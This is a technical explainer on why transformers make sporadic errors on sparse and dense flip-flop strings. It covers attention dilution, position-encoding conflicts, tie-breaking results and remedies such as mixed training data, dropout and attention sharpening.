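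Layer two finds the latest write. The score for position j is now proportional to

m_j + j/T,

where m_j is 1 if position j has a mark and 0 if not, and T is the length of the string. Since j/T is never more than 1, every marked position outscores every unmarked one, and among the marked positions the latest wins. That is always the bit of the most recent write, which stands one place after its `w`. The head copies this bit, and the feedforward network rounds the result to 0 or 1.

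Take the string `w 1 i 0 i 1 r 1 w 0 i 1 r 0`, with T = 14. At the last `r`, which is position 13, layer two produces these scores:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | w | 1 | i | 0 | i | 1 | r | 1 | w | 0 | i | 1 | r |
| Mark | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 1.07 | 1.14 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 1.64 | 1.71 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

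Position 10 has the highest score, so the answer is 0, which is correct. The 1 at position 12, the bit just before the read, scores only half as high.

Softmax gives every position some weight, so the construction also multiplies all the scores by a constant c to concentrate the weight on the highest-scoring position. With c = 10, position 10 gets about 67 percent of the weight and the `w` next to it gets nearly all the rest. With c = 100, position 10 gets 99.9 percent.

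Longer strings need a larger c, because neighboring positions differ by only 1/T. According to a lemma in *Sessa* (2026), a paper on a network that combines attention with recurrence, the top one of n positions gets at least a share 1 − δ of the weight if its score exceeds the second-highest by log((n − 1)/δ), using the natural logarithm. For 99 percent of the weight in a 512-token string, this gap is about 10.8, which makes c about 5,500. The lemma allows for the worst case, in which all the other scores equal the second-highest. In this construction they decrease steadily, so a c of about 2,400 is enough.

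### Having a solution and learning it

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, distinguish whether a network can get every answer right, whether it can do so with high confidence, and whether training finds such a network. They built a transformer that computes parity correctly for strings of any length, but when they trained transformers on parity, none learned it under any settings they tried. As one weight in their solution moves slightly away from its correct value, the loss rises and falls so rapidly that training would have trouble getting the weight back.

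Flip-flops are much easier to learn than parity, but some of the two-layer networks that Liu and colleagues trained never learned the ordinary strings.

This construction is one of several exact solutions, and a trained network may use another. Layer one could also mark the bits after reads, since a read always repeats the stored bit. Liu and colleagues mention a "dense" alternative for layer two, in which the head attends evenly to all writes of the correct type. If the stored bit is 0, it attends to every `w 0` in the string, and the average of many zeros is still zero. A single head operating only on the raw tokens can't do this, because its score for a given `w 0` is the same whatever the other writes are. Some other part of the network would first have to pass the stored bit to the reading position.

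### The short-memory explanation

A short memory can't explain the transformers' mistakes on dense strings, even if it reaches back dozens of instructions. Liu and colleagues compare a network with such a memory to an n-gram model (a language model that predicts each word from the few words before it). They note that if the network's window is much shorter than 1/(1 − p), it has to guess on most reads in FFL(p). For the sparse set, 1/(1 − p) is 50 instructions.

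To make only about one error on the 26,508 ordinary reads, a window model would need a window of about 42 instructions (0.8^42 is about 1 in 12,000, and half of the resulting guesses are right). On dense strings, the chance of 42 ignores in a row is 1 in 10^42, so this model would almost never make a mistake there. On sparse strings it would get almost a fifth of reads wrong, so a short memory could still account for some of the errors there.

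### How much weight one position can get

A better explanation starts from the softmax. Suppose that all of a head's scores lie between −s and s. The best case for one position is that it scores s and the other T − 1 positions all score −s. Its weight is then

e^s / (e^s + (T − 1)e^(−s)) = 1 − (T − 1)/(T − 1 + e^(2s)).

No position can get more than this. The limit s exists because a score is a product of two vectors and the learned matrices, so it can't be large unless the vectors or the weights are. Some values of the bound:

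| Score limit s | T = 512 | T = 5,120 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

With s = 3, a head reading a 512-token string must put more than half of its weight on the wrong positions even if it ranks the positions perfectly, an effect called attention dilution. But s has to rise by only about 1.15 to keep the same maximum weight when the string gets ten times longer.

The idea goes back to *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019), whose proof contains the same bound on attention weights. The paper shows that if a transformer's parameters stay fixed, changing one symbol of an n-symbol input changes the final output by at most an amount proportional to 1/n, because each layer passes on only a small share of the change to other positions and the number of layers doesn't grow with the input. So when the answer depends on a single symbol,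 as it does on the last written bit, the network's confidence has to fall as the string gets longer. In a recurrent network, one changed input can flip the final state at any length.

Hahn also stressed that this settles little about real networks, because a transformer can be perfect up to any maximum length if its weights, heads or layers grow with that length. The flip-flop strings in the main experiments always have 512 tokens, so a network could learn scores large enough to handle them.

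### Why a diluted answer can still be right

A head that puts 44 percent of its attention weight on the right bit can still give the right answer. The value matrix determines what the other 56 percent adds to the output, and it can map every ignored token to zero. The output is then 0.44 times the right value, which is weaker but still points in the right direction.

Chiang and Cholak give a clear example with a task called FIRST, which asks whether a string of bits starts with a 1. Their exact solution gives zero value to every position except the first. It is correct at any length, but its confidence falls toward 50% as the string grows.

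Layer normalization, a standard component of transformers, can restore much of the lost strength by rescaling each vector to a fixed size, which amplifies faint signals. In practice, programmers add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and this limits the rescaling. Chiang and Cholak found that with this constant their solution still lost confidence on long strings, though more slowly. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) also argues that normalizing after the attention step can undo some of the dilution.

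Trained networks are unlikely to reach the clean solution, however, because they rarely learn values of exactly zero. Chiang and Cholak therefore also study a flawed version in which the other positions keep their values. If the first position's attention score is c higher than each of the others, softmax gives it e^c times as much weight as each of them. The first position is sure to outweigh the other n − 1 positions combined only if e^c is larger than n − 1. A network that learned a c just large enough for short strings will get some long ones wrong.

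Their experiments fit this account. They trained transformers on FIRST with strings of up to 10, 30, 100 or 300 bits and tested them on strings of 1,000 bits, averaging over 20 runs. None of the four groups was perfect, and the group trained on the shortest strings barely beat guessing. Models trained on shorter strings gave less weight to the first position. When they multiplied the scores by log n, which increases the first position's weight relative to each other position as the string gets longer, all four groups reached perfect accuracy.

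### Rival writes in dense strings

The network can't erase outdated writes the way it erases ignored tokens, because the value matrix handles one token at a time and treats an outdated `w 0` the same as the current one. Only the attention scores can separate them. Liu and colleagues conclude that, with layer normalization, dilution is harmless as long as the number of writes stays below some limit. Dilution can matter on dense strings, which contain far more writes than the training strings.

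In the voting picture, we can roughly estimate the size of the effect by assuming that the ignored tokens have no influence, the latest write has 25 votes (a lead of about 3.2), and every earlier write has one vote.

- **A typical training string** has about 26 writes. Even if all 25 earlier writes hold the opposite bit, which happens about once in 33 million strings, they only tie with the latest one.
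- **A typical dense string** has about 115 writes. The read goes wrong if the earlier writes favor the opposite bit by more than 25 votes. With 114 fair coin flips, this happens about 1 percent of the time.

So the same network can be practically perfect on its training data and get 1 percent of reads wrong at the end of dense strings. This model is simplified, because in a real network the scores of earlier writes differ, and recent ones probably count for more. Still, it makes a testable prediction that if dilution causes the dense errors, they should occur mostly where many earlier writes hold the opposite bit. Liu and colleagues call dilution a potential cause but don't report such a test.

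Training on FFL(0.8) also does little to increase the lead further. Once the network answers the ordinary strings correctly and confidently, the loss is close to zero and the weights barely change. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, suggest this as one reason the scores in real language models stay in a narrow range.

### Other evidence that softmax attention loses focus

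In a simpler experiment on the same problem, Veličković and colleagues trained a network with a single attention head to find the largest item in a set and report which of ten classes it belonged to. The training sets had 5 to 16 items. Accuracy, averaged over ten seeds, was 98.6 percent with 16 items, 81.3 percent with 256, 53.8 percent with 1,024 and 12.4 percent with 16,384. Guessing would give 10 percent. The attention weights spread out as the sets grew, even though the items came from the same distribution.

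They also prove that this must eventually happen in any transformer whose input vectors come from a finite set. Because the possible inputs are limited and the model's parameters are fixed, the attention scores stay within a fixed range, so the attention weight on each item must approach zero as the number of items grows.

To see how far real models are from this point, they ran a code file of about 4,000 tokens through two of Google's Gemma language models and measured each head's spread, the difference between its highest and lowest score. The spread, which corresponds to 2s in the bound above, averaged 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger one. At the end of such a file, a head with a spread of 5.7 can put at most about 7 percent of its weight on any one token. But the largest spread in the smaller model was 14.8, which allows 99.8 percent. A language model may therefore have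 some heads that are sharp enough for exact lookups over thousands of tokens and many that aren't.

More recent analyses disagree about how fast the scores must grow with the length n for attention to stay focused. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) attributes part of the disagreement to assumptions about the scores. If the scores behave like independent draws from a bell curve, a scale of about √(log n) is enough, while the paper's geometric model of attention requires about log n. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain the range of answers by counting how many competitors lie within each distance of the top score. The required scale depends on the number of close competitors, not on length alone.

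This helps explain the flip-flop results, because all the test strings have the same length. The bound with T = 512 is the same for ordinary, sparse and dense strings, so it can't by itself account for a network succeeding on one kind and failing on another. The number of close rivals, however, changes from about 25 earlier writes to about 114. Heads face different numbers of rivals, so one adjustment for length may not suit all of them, and *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues for setting the scale separately for each head.

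Dilution also appears in work on much longer inputs. As the number of documents in the input grows, models can fail to find the right one, which *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes to the spreading of softmax weights.

### What dilution leaves unexplained

Sparse strings have only three or four writes, so the latest write competes with fewer earlier writes for attention than in training. But they contain more ignored tokens, with about 249 ignore instructions per string compared with about 203 in FFL(0.8). If a network hasn't fully erased the ignored tokens, the extra ones could cause a few more errors, but an increase of less than a quarter seems too small to be the main cause.

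Liu and colleagues also trained networks with all attention scores multiplied by a constant, which makes the softmax sharper or softer. The glitches remained and mostly became more frequent. This is weak evidence against dilution, since training can cancel a constant factor by adjusting the weights. A sharper softmax only helps if the right position already has the highest score; otherwise, it moves even more weight to the wrong position. In a 2025 talk, Liu and colleagues linked dilution mainly to errors on dense strings, and errors on sparse strings to the position encoding, which can give the highest score to the wrong token.

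## Selecting the most recent write with position encodings

To find the latest write, an attention head has to combine a token's content (whether it belongs to a write) with its position (how late it comes) in a single score. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* gives a reason to expect this to be difficult. Attention sums information without regard to order, so a head can reliably pick out the last write only if its weights depend strongly on position. But a strong position effect also raises the scores of ignored tokens that come after the write.

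### Content and position compete in one score

Standard attention adds the effects of a token's content and position on its score. A token's key is a linear function of a vector that contains both its identity and its position, so a later position raises the score of an ignored token as much as it raises the score of a write. ALiBi makes the sum explicit by subtracting from the content score an amount proportional to distance.

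A simplified model, with made-up weights and not taken from any paper, shows how this causes a conflict. Suppose an attention head gives the token at position j a score of b·j, plus a bonus B if the token is the bit of a write. B is how strongly the head favors writes, and b is how strongly it favors later tokens.

Dense strings require a large b. In the worst case, every instruction is a write and all the older writes hold the opposite bit from the latest one. The written bits are two positions apart, so if the latest has a weight of 1, the softmax gives the older ones weights of e^(−2b), e^(−4b), e^(−6b) and so on, which add up to

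e^(−2b) / (1 − e^(−2b)).

The latest write outweighs the rest only if this sum is below 1, which requires b to exceed (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35. B doesn't affect this threshold, because the other tokens in the sum are also writes and get the same bonus.

Sparse strings then require a very large B. If the only write is at the start of the string and the final read comes 510 tokens later, the read's position score is 510b higher than the write's. With b at 0.347, B must be greater than about 177 for the write to get the highest score. For comparison, the largest spread of scores that Veličković and colleagues found in any head of the smaller Gemma model was 14.8.

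Other values of b give the following:

| b | Total weight of older writes in the dense worst case (latest write = 1) | B needed for a 510-token gap | Longest gap if B is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.5 | 26 | 400 tokens |
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 51 | 200 tokens |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 102 | 100 tokens |
| 0.347 | 1.0 | 177 | 58 tokens |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 255 | 40 tokens |

For a fixed B, a higher b makes the head more reliable on dense strings and less reliable on sparse ones. Improving on both requires raising B and b together, which makes the scores much larger.

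The training strings put little pressure on the network to do this. If b is below about 0.30, the head usually gets a read wrong when the latest write comes directly after three writes of the opposite bit, because those three together outweigh it. This pattern occurs in about one read in 8,000 in FFL(0.8), or roughly 500 reads in a whole training run. In the dense test set it occurs in about 1 percent of reads, a share 90 times as large. Very long gaps are also rare in training but common in the sparse set. Training can therefore produce values of b and B that work for almost every training read but fail on both kinds of rare string.

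Liu and colleagues found a trade-off of this kind. When they trained networks for longer, or on more strings from FFL(0.8), errors became rarer on sparse strings and more common on dense ones. Position encodings that follow a fixed formula helped on dense strings but had no clear benefit on sparse ones. Both findings fit the model, though they don't show that this conflict is the cause.

### Three ways to ease the conflict

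B can be smaller if the value matrix maps ignored tokens to zero, as in the clean solution to dilution. The write then doesn't need the highest score and only has to leave a signal that later layers can detect. In exact arithmetic, any B would work, but in practice the signal fades very quickly with distance. With b = 0.347 and B = 20, the write's weight after 510 tokens is less than 10^−68, which is smaller than any positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent. If later layers can recover a signal of one part in a million, the longest gap the head can handle at B = 20 grows from 58 tokens to about 94, still far short of the longest gaps.

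If the network also marks the bits after reads, the relevant gap runs back only to the last read or write. About a tenth of sparse reads come after 100 or more ignores in a row, so their gap is still at least 200 tokens, which requires a B of about 69.

A network with several layers can avoid adding the two effects. Suppose an earlier layer sets m_j to 1 for writes and 0 for all other tokens. The feedforward network can then compute max(0, m_j + j/T − 1), which equals j/T for a write and exactly 0 for every other token. If the next layer uses this number in its scores, only writes get a bonus for being recent. B then only has to outweigh the number of ignored tokens, and a value a little over 6 is enough for 510 of them. Transformers can therefore avoid the conflict, but training has to find this solution. Opper and colleagues propose threshold relative attention, which is meant to do something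 similar within the attention step by filtering tokens on content before it takes distance into account.

### A condition for working at every length

Liu and colleagues prove a related result about a smaller network, with one layer and one head. The network must simulate the bare flip-flop automaton by outputting the stored bit after each input. It uses a linear position encoding, in which one entry of each token's vector holds the token's position divided by a large constant C, and the other entries hold the token's identity.

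Let x_i be the token at position i, where the network is working out its answer, and x_j a token it might attend to. Multiplying out the query and the key gives a score with four terms:

s(i, j) = c(x_i, x_j) + a(x_i)·j/C + d(x_j)·i/C + g·i·j/C²

The term c compares the two tokens, a sets how much a later position j counts, and d is a bonus that depends on the kind of token at j and grows with i. The last term multiplies the two positions by a coefficient g, which is the dot product of the position columns of the query and key matrices.

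The result is that the network can be perfect on strings of every length only if g = 0, which means that the two vectors are orthogonal (at right angles). This is true however the network represents the three inputs. The proof rules out the alternatives one at a time:

- **g can't be positive.** Take a string with one write at the start followed by nothing but "do nothing" inputs, with T inputs in all. At the last position, the write's score changes at most in proportion to T. The last token's own score contains g·T²/C². If g is positive, this term outgrows everything else, so in a long enough string the head attends to the last token, which holds no bit.
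- **g can't be negative.** Take a string that starts with "write 1", has "write 0" at position T − 1, and has "do nothing" everywhere else. At the last position, the old write's score again changes at most in proportion to T. The new write's score contains g·T(T − 1)/C². If g is negative, this eventually pushes the new write below the old one, and the head returns 1 instead of 0.

In the simplified model, g makes b depend on the read's position in the string. Suppose b starts at 0.35 and falls by 0.0001 with each position. It is still 0.30 at position 500, so a network trained on strings of that length would barely be affected. It reaches zero at position 3,500, and beyond that the head favors the oldest write.

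The condition is necessary but not sufficient. The second layer of the construction for fixed-length strings meets the condition because its queries don't use position. But the token at position j scores m_j + j/T, where m_j is 1 for a write and 0 for an ignored token, so an ignored token more than T positions after the latest write outscores that write. If T is 512, the construction can fail on a string of 2,000 tokens.

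Some heads do work at every length, at least in exact arithmetic. One example has the score

s(i, j) = j + 2·i·m_j.

The query is (1, i) and the key is (j, 2m_j), so their position columns, (0, 1) and (1, 0), are orthogonal. An ignored token scores at most i, since its position is at most i. Every write scores more than 2i, and a later write always outscores an earlier one. Even with soft attention, the older writes together never have more than about 58 percent of the latest write's weight. The construction works because the bonus for being a write grows with the length of the string and always exceeds the bonus for being recent. By position 10,000, writes score above 20,000.

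This analysis covers a very simplified setting. The baseline transformer has many more heads, and few of the position encodings in use are linear in this sense. ALiBi's position term depends only on the distance between two tokens, so it has no product of positions to cancel. The result also concerns strings of unlimited length, so by itself it can't explain errors on test strings no longer than the training strings.

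Liu and colleagues conclude, more modestly, that even hard attention can be brittle, since a head can put nearly all its weight on one token and still choose the wrong one. They take this as a sign that training may get stuck in bad local optima, which are parameter settings that no small change improves, but they don't try to prove this. They report that attention in one small trained model drifted away from the correct write as strings got longer.

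### Ties broken toward the earliest or the latest position

In *Unique Hard Attention*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025) study what networks with hard attention can do without position encodings. Without them, two identical tokens can easily get the same score, so a head needs a rule for breaking ties. It can choose either the earliest or the latest of the tied positions.

For flip-flop strings, the tie-breaking rule determines whether an attention head retrieves the correct write. Suppose a head gives every write a score of 1 and everything else a score of 0. It finds the most recent write in one step if it breaks ties toward the latest position, but returns the first write in the string if it breaks them toward the earliest.

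Jerad and colleagues prove that breaking ties toward the latest position is strictly more expressive. The argument has two parts.

1. Latest-position attention can imitate the earliest-position kind in two steps. Suppose there are matching tokens at positions 3, 8 and 11. One layer marks every position that has a match somewhere before it, which includes 8 and 11 but not 3. The next layer looks for a match without a mark, and the only one is at position 3.
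2. Earliest-position attention can't always imitate the latest-position kind. For example, a latest-position head can read the token directly before the current one, by giving all earlier tokens the same score. An earliest-position head could do this only if the previous token were the sole match, and that can't be true at every position in the string.

They also work out exactly which languages each kind of network can recognize, assuming that numbers have fixed precision and each position attends only to the positions before it. Latest-position networks can recognize all the star-free languages, which don't require counting in cycles and include the flip-flop language. Earliest-position networks can recognize only languages whose automata never return to a state they have left. The flip-flop automaton does return, because writing 0, then 1, then 0 takes it from state 0 to state 1 and back.

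Real transformers use soft attention. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) proves that, under the same assumptions, soft attention can do exactly what earliest-position attention can do. Intuitively, soft attention falls short because a layer can mark the first write in a string by checking that no write comes before it, but it can't mark the last write in the same way. Whether another write follows depends on tokens not yet available at that position.

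Li and Cotterell also tested the prediction on trained networks. They used FIRST, the task that Chiang and Cholak studied, and LAST, which asks whether a string ends with a given symbol. LAST is in effect a flip-flop task in which every input is a write and the only read comes at the end. They trained transformers without position encodings on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500, with five seeds and three learning rates for each task:

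| Task | Transformer, best run | Transformer, mean | LSTM, every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST | 100% | 99.4% | 100% |
| LAST | 64.8% | 57.3% | 100% |

The transformers nearly always learned to find the first symbol, but none of the 15 runs learned to find the last one reliably. Numerical underflow can't explain the failure, because the strings were short enough for attention to cover every position at 32-bit precision.

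Jerad and colleagues suggest that the errors on flip-flop strings have the same cause, since a soft-attention transformer can't locate the most recent write. They add that this may partly explain why encodings that favor recent tokens, like ALiBi, work well in practice.

### Why a fixed-length solution still exists

The theorem doesn't apply to the two-layer construction, which uses soft attention and answers every read correctly. The theorem assumes that the model has no position encodings and that one set of weights must work at every length. The construction adds j/T to each score, which breaks ties toward the latest write, and its values of T and the scaling constant c are specific to one length.

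Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, turn this trick into a general method and mention flip-flops as an example of where tie-breaking is needed. Suppose a head's scores for a string of n tokens are such that the top score is at least 1 above any lower one. The method has two steps:

1. Add j/(2n) to the score at each position j. This is never more than one half, so it settles ties without letting a lower-scoring token overtake a higher-scoring one.
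2. Multiply all the scores by 2γn, where γ sets how close the result is to hard attention.

The output then differs from that of latest-position hard attention by at most 4e^(−γ) times the largest value. With γ = 3, the error is below 0.2 for a stored bit of 0 or 1, so a feedforward network can round the result to the exact bit. For a 512-token string, γ = 3 corresponds to b = 3 and B = 3,072 in the simplified model. These values leave a wide margin in both the worst dense case and the longest gap.

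The method requires n in advance, which isn't available to a language model generating text one token at a time. Yang and colleagues therefore give a version that subtracts 1/j from the score instead. This also favors later positions and uses only the current position i rather than n, but the scores have to grow in proportion to i², reaching the hundreds of thousands by the end of a 512-token string. In both versions, either the position signal or the scaling of the scores has to keep growing as strings get longer. For the version that uses n, they argue that a scaling factor proportional to n is about the best one can expect, because of Hahn's limit on how much one changed symbol can affect the output.

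None of these theorems establishes which solution training will find. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, checked seven theories of what transformers can do against results from training small transformers and testing large language models. No single theory explained the pattern of successes and failures. Predictions that a task is hard were much more accurate than predictions that it is easy, partly because an "easy" prediction often relies on a hand-built solution that training may never reach. This is a reason to give some weight to the soft-attention result on flip-flops.

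But Altabaa and colleagues also warn that a theory can correctly predict failure for the wrong reason. Several theories predict that transformers can't compute parity, and trained transformers do fail at it. Yet they fail even on their training data, which suggests a difficulty in training rather than a limit on what the network can express. Almost all the flip-flop networks get every ordinary string right, so their problem is different.

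The position encoding also strongly affected whether a trained transformer worked on longer strings, and different tasks needed different encodings. Transformers that Opper and colleagues trained without position encodings made a mistake in nearly every dense flip-flop string, where the order of many writes matters most.

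## Reducing the errors with data, scale and regularization

Liu and colleagues tried to remove the errors by changing the training data, training for longer, building bigger networks, and adjusting the many small settings of the training procedure. They tested roughly 400 configurations, and each group of 25 runs took about four hours on one graphics processor.

### Training on the rare strings

The most direct remedy is to put the rare strings into the training data. Liu and colleagues trained the baseline network on equal parts of ordinary, sparse and dense strings, which worked much better than anything else they tried. Errors fell sharply on all three kinds of string, and in 6 of the 25 runs they found none.

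They give the ignore probability for the ordinary part of the mixture as 0.9 in the main text and 0.8 in the appendix; the usual training data also uses 0.8. A string has about 14 writes at 0.9 and 26 at 0.8. Both numbers fall well between those of sparse and dense strings, so the discrepancy probably matters little for the result, but anyone repeating the experiment has to choose one of the two probabilities.

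An ordinary training run almost certainly has no read that follows 100 or more ignores in a row. If a third of the 160,000 training strings are sparse, the mixture has about 18,000 such reads. But a sparse string has only three or four reads, while a dense one has about 115. If every read counts equally in the loss, sparse strings therefore supply about 2.4 percent of the training signal.

The other 19 runs still made errors, though training for three or ten times as many steps reduced the number of unusually bad runs. A practitioner could also train several networks and keep one that makes no errors. If 24 percent of runs are error-free, the chance of getting at least one in ten runs is about 94 percent. But that 24 percent comes from only 25 runs, and the true share could be between about 9 and 45 percent.

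A test run without errors also doesn't prove that a network is right on every input. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) asked how many test examples such a proof would take. Forty input positions that each hold a 0 or a 1 can form about a trillion patterns. For each pattern, one can build a network that is wrong only on some inputs with that pattern. A test example contains only one pattern, so it can reveal the error in only one of these networks, and ruling them all out takes about a trillion examples. For a type of transformer with hard attention, the paper proves that one extra attention head and six extra numbers per token are enough to make such networks possible.

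This is a worst-case result, and training might never produce such a network. But when Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained transformers to recognize correct binary additions, some that made no errors in extensive checks still made mistakes on a larger test set. Different networks often failed on different inputs. If that also holds for flip-flops, comparing the answers of several networks that made no errors in testing would catch some of their remaining errors.

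### Does this only remove the need to extrapolate?

Liu and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a network trained on sparse and dense strings no longer has to extrapolate to them. In a 2025 talk, they presented this result as a performance ceiling for the other remedies. It indicates how well the same network can do when its training data include the kinds of strings it is tested on.

The objection matters most outside the flip-flop task, because nobody has a complete list of the rare patterns in ordinary text, whereas rare flip-flop strings are easy to identify and generate in any quantity. Even for flip-flops, the mixture leaves gaps. For example, a string with 100 writes followed by 150 ignores is legal but so unlikely under all three distributions that training will never include one. Liu and colleagues don't report a test on strings like this.

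There is some evidence that a few rare examples are enough, and that models trained on varied data learn a rule that also works on cases outside it. Either would weaken the objection.

In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on 5,000 multiplications of numbers with up to 5 digits by numbers with up to 3. The networks failed completely on longer numbers. When the researchers replaced 50 of the examples with multiplications of 35-digit numbers, a method they call priming, the networks reached nearly 100 percent accuracy on both lengths. Priming didn't work with fewer than 25 long examples.

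The number of rare examples needed grew much more slowly than the training set. To reach 90 percent accuracy on 35-digit numbers, the networks needed about 30 long examples in a training set of 1,000, 70 in a set of 10,000 and 100 in a set of 100,000. When trained first on short numbers and then on long ones, they needed about 1,000 long examples and lost the ability to multiply short numbers.

Priming can have little effect when it adds very few examples. In *Reconstructing conformal field theoretical compositions with Transformers* (2026), a physics study with about 3 million training examples, networks trained without priming scored 82.9 percent on theories with a larger "central charge" (roughly, a measure of a theory's complexity) than those in training. Adding 30 of these harder examples to the training data raised accuracy to only 84.7 percent, adding 300 raised it to 85.4 percent,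 and adding 3,000, or 0.1 percent of the data, raised it to 93.3 percent.

The mix also affects how long training takes. In *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025), transformers learned from a mix of simple sequences, in which each symbol depends on the one before, and complex sequences, in which each symbol depends on the previous three. As the share of simple sequences rose from 10 to 90 percent, the networks needed more steps to learn the complex rule and tended to apply the simple one instead.

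If 1 percent were enough for flip-flops, a training run would need 1,600 rare strings. If half of them were sparse, those 800 would contain about 270 reads after 100 or more ignores. But none of these three studies used flip-flops or required zero errors. A small share of rare strings might remove most of the errors but not the last few.

In their multiplication experiments, Jelassi and colleagues found that networks primed only with 35-digit numbers didn't learn the lengths in between, and those primed only with even lengths learned only even lengths. With 500 examples spread over every length from 6 to 35, accuracy was above 95 percent at all of them. The networks seem to have learned the lengths in their data and generalized little to neighboring ones.

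### When varied data teach a general rule

*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result on a task closer to flip-flops. A "trigger" token appears twice in a string, and the network must repeat the token that followed the first trigger. In every training string, the amount of filler before the first trigger equals the amount between the two triggers. The answer is therefore always in the middle, so a network can score 100 percent either by finding the earlier trigger, which is the real rule, or by looking at the middle position.

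They found that the variety of filler lengths determines which of these the network learns. Each filler length ℓ points the network to a different middle position, so variety splits the positional signal into many weak parts. The signal for the real rule is the same at every length and keeps adding up. The balance between the two is

R = max_ℓ (q_ℓ / ℓ) / Σ_ℓ (q_ℓ / ℓ),

where q_ℓ is the share of training strings with filler length ℓ. If every string has a filler length of 3, R is 1. If lengths from 3 to 8 are equally common, R is about 0.27. For lengths from 10 to 15 it is about 0.20, so longer strings help even when the number of different lengths stays the same. They also cost more, because the computation in attention grows with the square of the length.

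Kawata and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer network learns the real rule when R is below a threshold, and that it then gets strings right even when the answer isn't in the middle, a case it never saw in training. A three-layer transformer with ordinary training behaved similarly, though the transition was more gradual.

One suspected cause of errors on sparse flip-flop strings is that the network weighs a token's position too heavily relative to its content. Training on strings with widely varying gaps should weaken this reliance on position, so the rare strings in the mixture may help beyond filling in missing cases. However, the trigger task has no overwriting, so it is no guide to dense strings, where the network must choose the latest of many writes.

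### More data, longer training and bigger networks

One can produce more data of the usual kind without knowing which strings are rare. Liu and colleagues trained networks for 3 and 10 times as many steps on FFL(0.8), using either fresh strings or repeats of the same ones. Both versions reduced accuracy on dense strings, and their gains on sparse strings were orders of magnitude smaller than those from the mixture.

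Longer training can improve how the network handles familiar strings, but it supplies essentially none of the strings in the rare test sets. A baseline run would have to be about 1,900 times longer before one could expect a single read after 100 or more ignores. Dense strings are even less likely to appear. Among the 1.6 million strings in a run ten times longer than the baseline, the densest would have roughly 50 writes, less than half as many as a typical dense test string.

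The 64 network sizes tested covered every combination of 2, 4, 6 or 8 layers, embeddings of 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 numbers per token, and 2, 4, 8 or 16 attention heads per layer. Depth, embedding size and number of heads each had no steady effect on the errors. Networks with far more weights than the task needs didn't do reliably better or worse than small ones.

The sweep stops at 101 million weights, so it doesn't rule out an effect at the scale of large language models. Larger models are usually also trained on more varied data. The flip-flop experiments separate model size from data variety, and data variety made the large difference.

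### Dropout, position encodings and other settings

The next group of remedies, called regularization, changes how the network learns from the same data by discouraging it from fitting that data too closely. One reason to use regularization, according to Liu and colleagues, is that better data aren't always available.

Their biggest success here was dropout, which sets a random selection of numbers inside the network to zero during training so that the network can't depend on any one of them. They applied it separately to attention, to the feedforward layers and to the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network. Embedding dropout at a rate of 0.5, which removes half of the numbers, cut errors on sparse strings by a factor of about 100.

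Liu and colleagues don't establish why this works. It may force the network to store a token's identity in many redundant numbers, which would make the signal from a write more robust over a long gap. Some errors still remained.

They also compared learned position vectors, a fixed sine-wave formula, RoPE, ALiBi and no position encoding. The fixed encodings did little for sparse strings but gave the best results of any single remedy on dense ones. This is consistent with a network that learns its position signal from strings with about 26 writes, which leaves the signal too weak for strings with 115.

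*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* later reported better results. Networks with ALiBi, or with a related scheme called NAPE, solved both the sparse and the dense version almost perfectly, while RoPE did better on sparse strings. The training setup differs from the one in 2023, so it's unclear how much of the improvement is due to the position encoding. The networks also still made some errors, so they don't meet the worst-case standard.

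Other settings helped less:

- Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. It changed the error rates but never removed the errors. It may even work against the large attention scores that a sharp lookup needs.
- The learning rate and two other settings of the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) made no significant difference. Liu and colleagues varied the learning rate thirtyfold, from 0.0001 to 0.003.

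### Attention sharpening

If soft attention spreads its weight too widely, one can penalize the spreading directly. Attention sharpening adds a term to the training loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ · R(α),

where α is the list of attention weights at one position of one head, R measures how spread out they are, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues averaged R over all the heads in the network and tried three versions of it:

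- **Entropy:** R(α) = −Σ_j α_j log α_j
- **Negative L2 norm:** R(α) = −√(Σ_j α_j²)
- **Negative L∞ norm:** R(α) = −max_j α_j

Each of them gets smaller as the weight gathers on fewer positions. With four positions, the values are:

| Attention weights | Entropy | Negative L2 | Negative L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | −0.97 | −0.97 |

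Training lowers the total loss, so it pushes heads from the first row toward the second. This push continues after the answers are right, unlike the push from the prediction loss.

The penalty alone can't direct the weight to the right place, because R is the same whether a head puts 97 percent of its weight on an outdated write or on the latest one. Only the prediction loss distinguishes the two, and only if the training strings contain cases where the choice changes the answer. Some sharpened networks ended up concentrating their attention on the wrong write.

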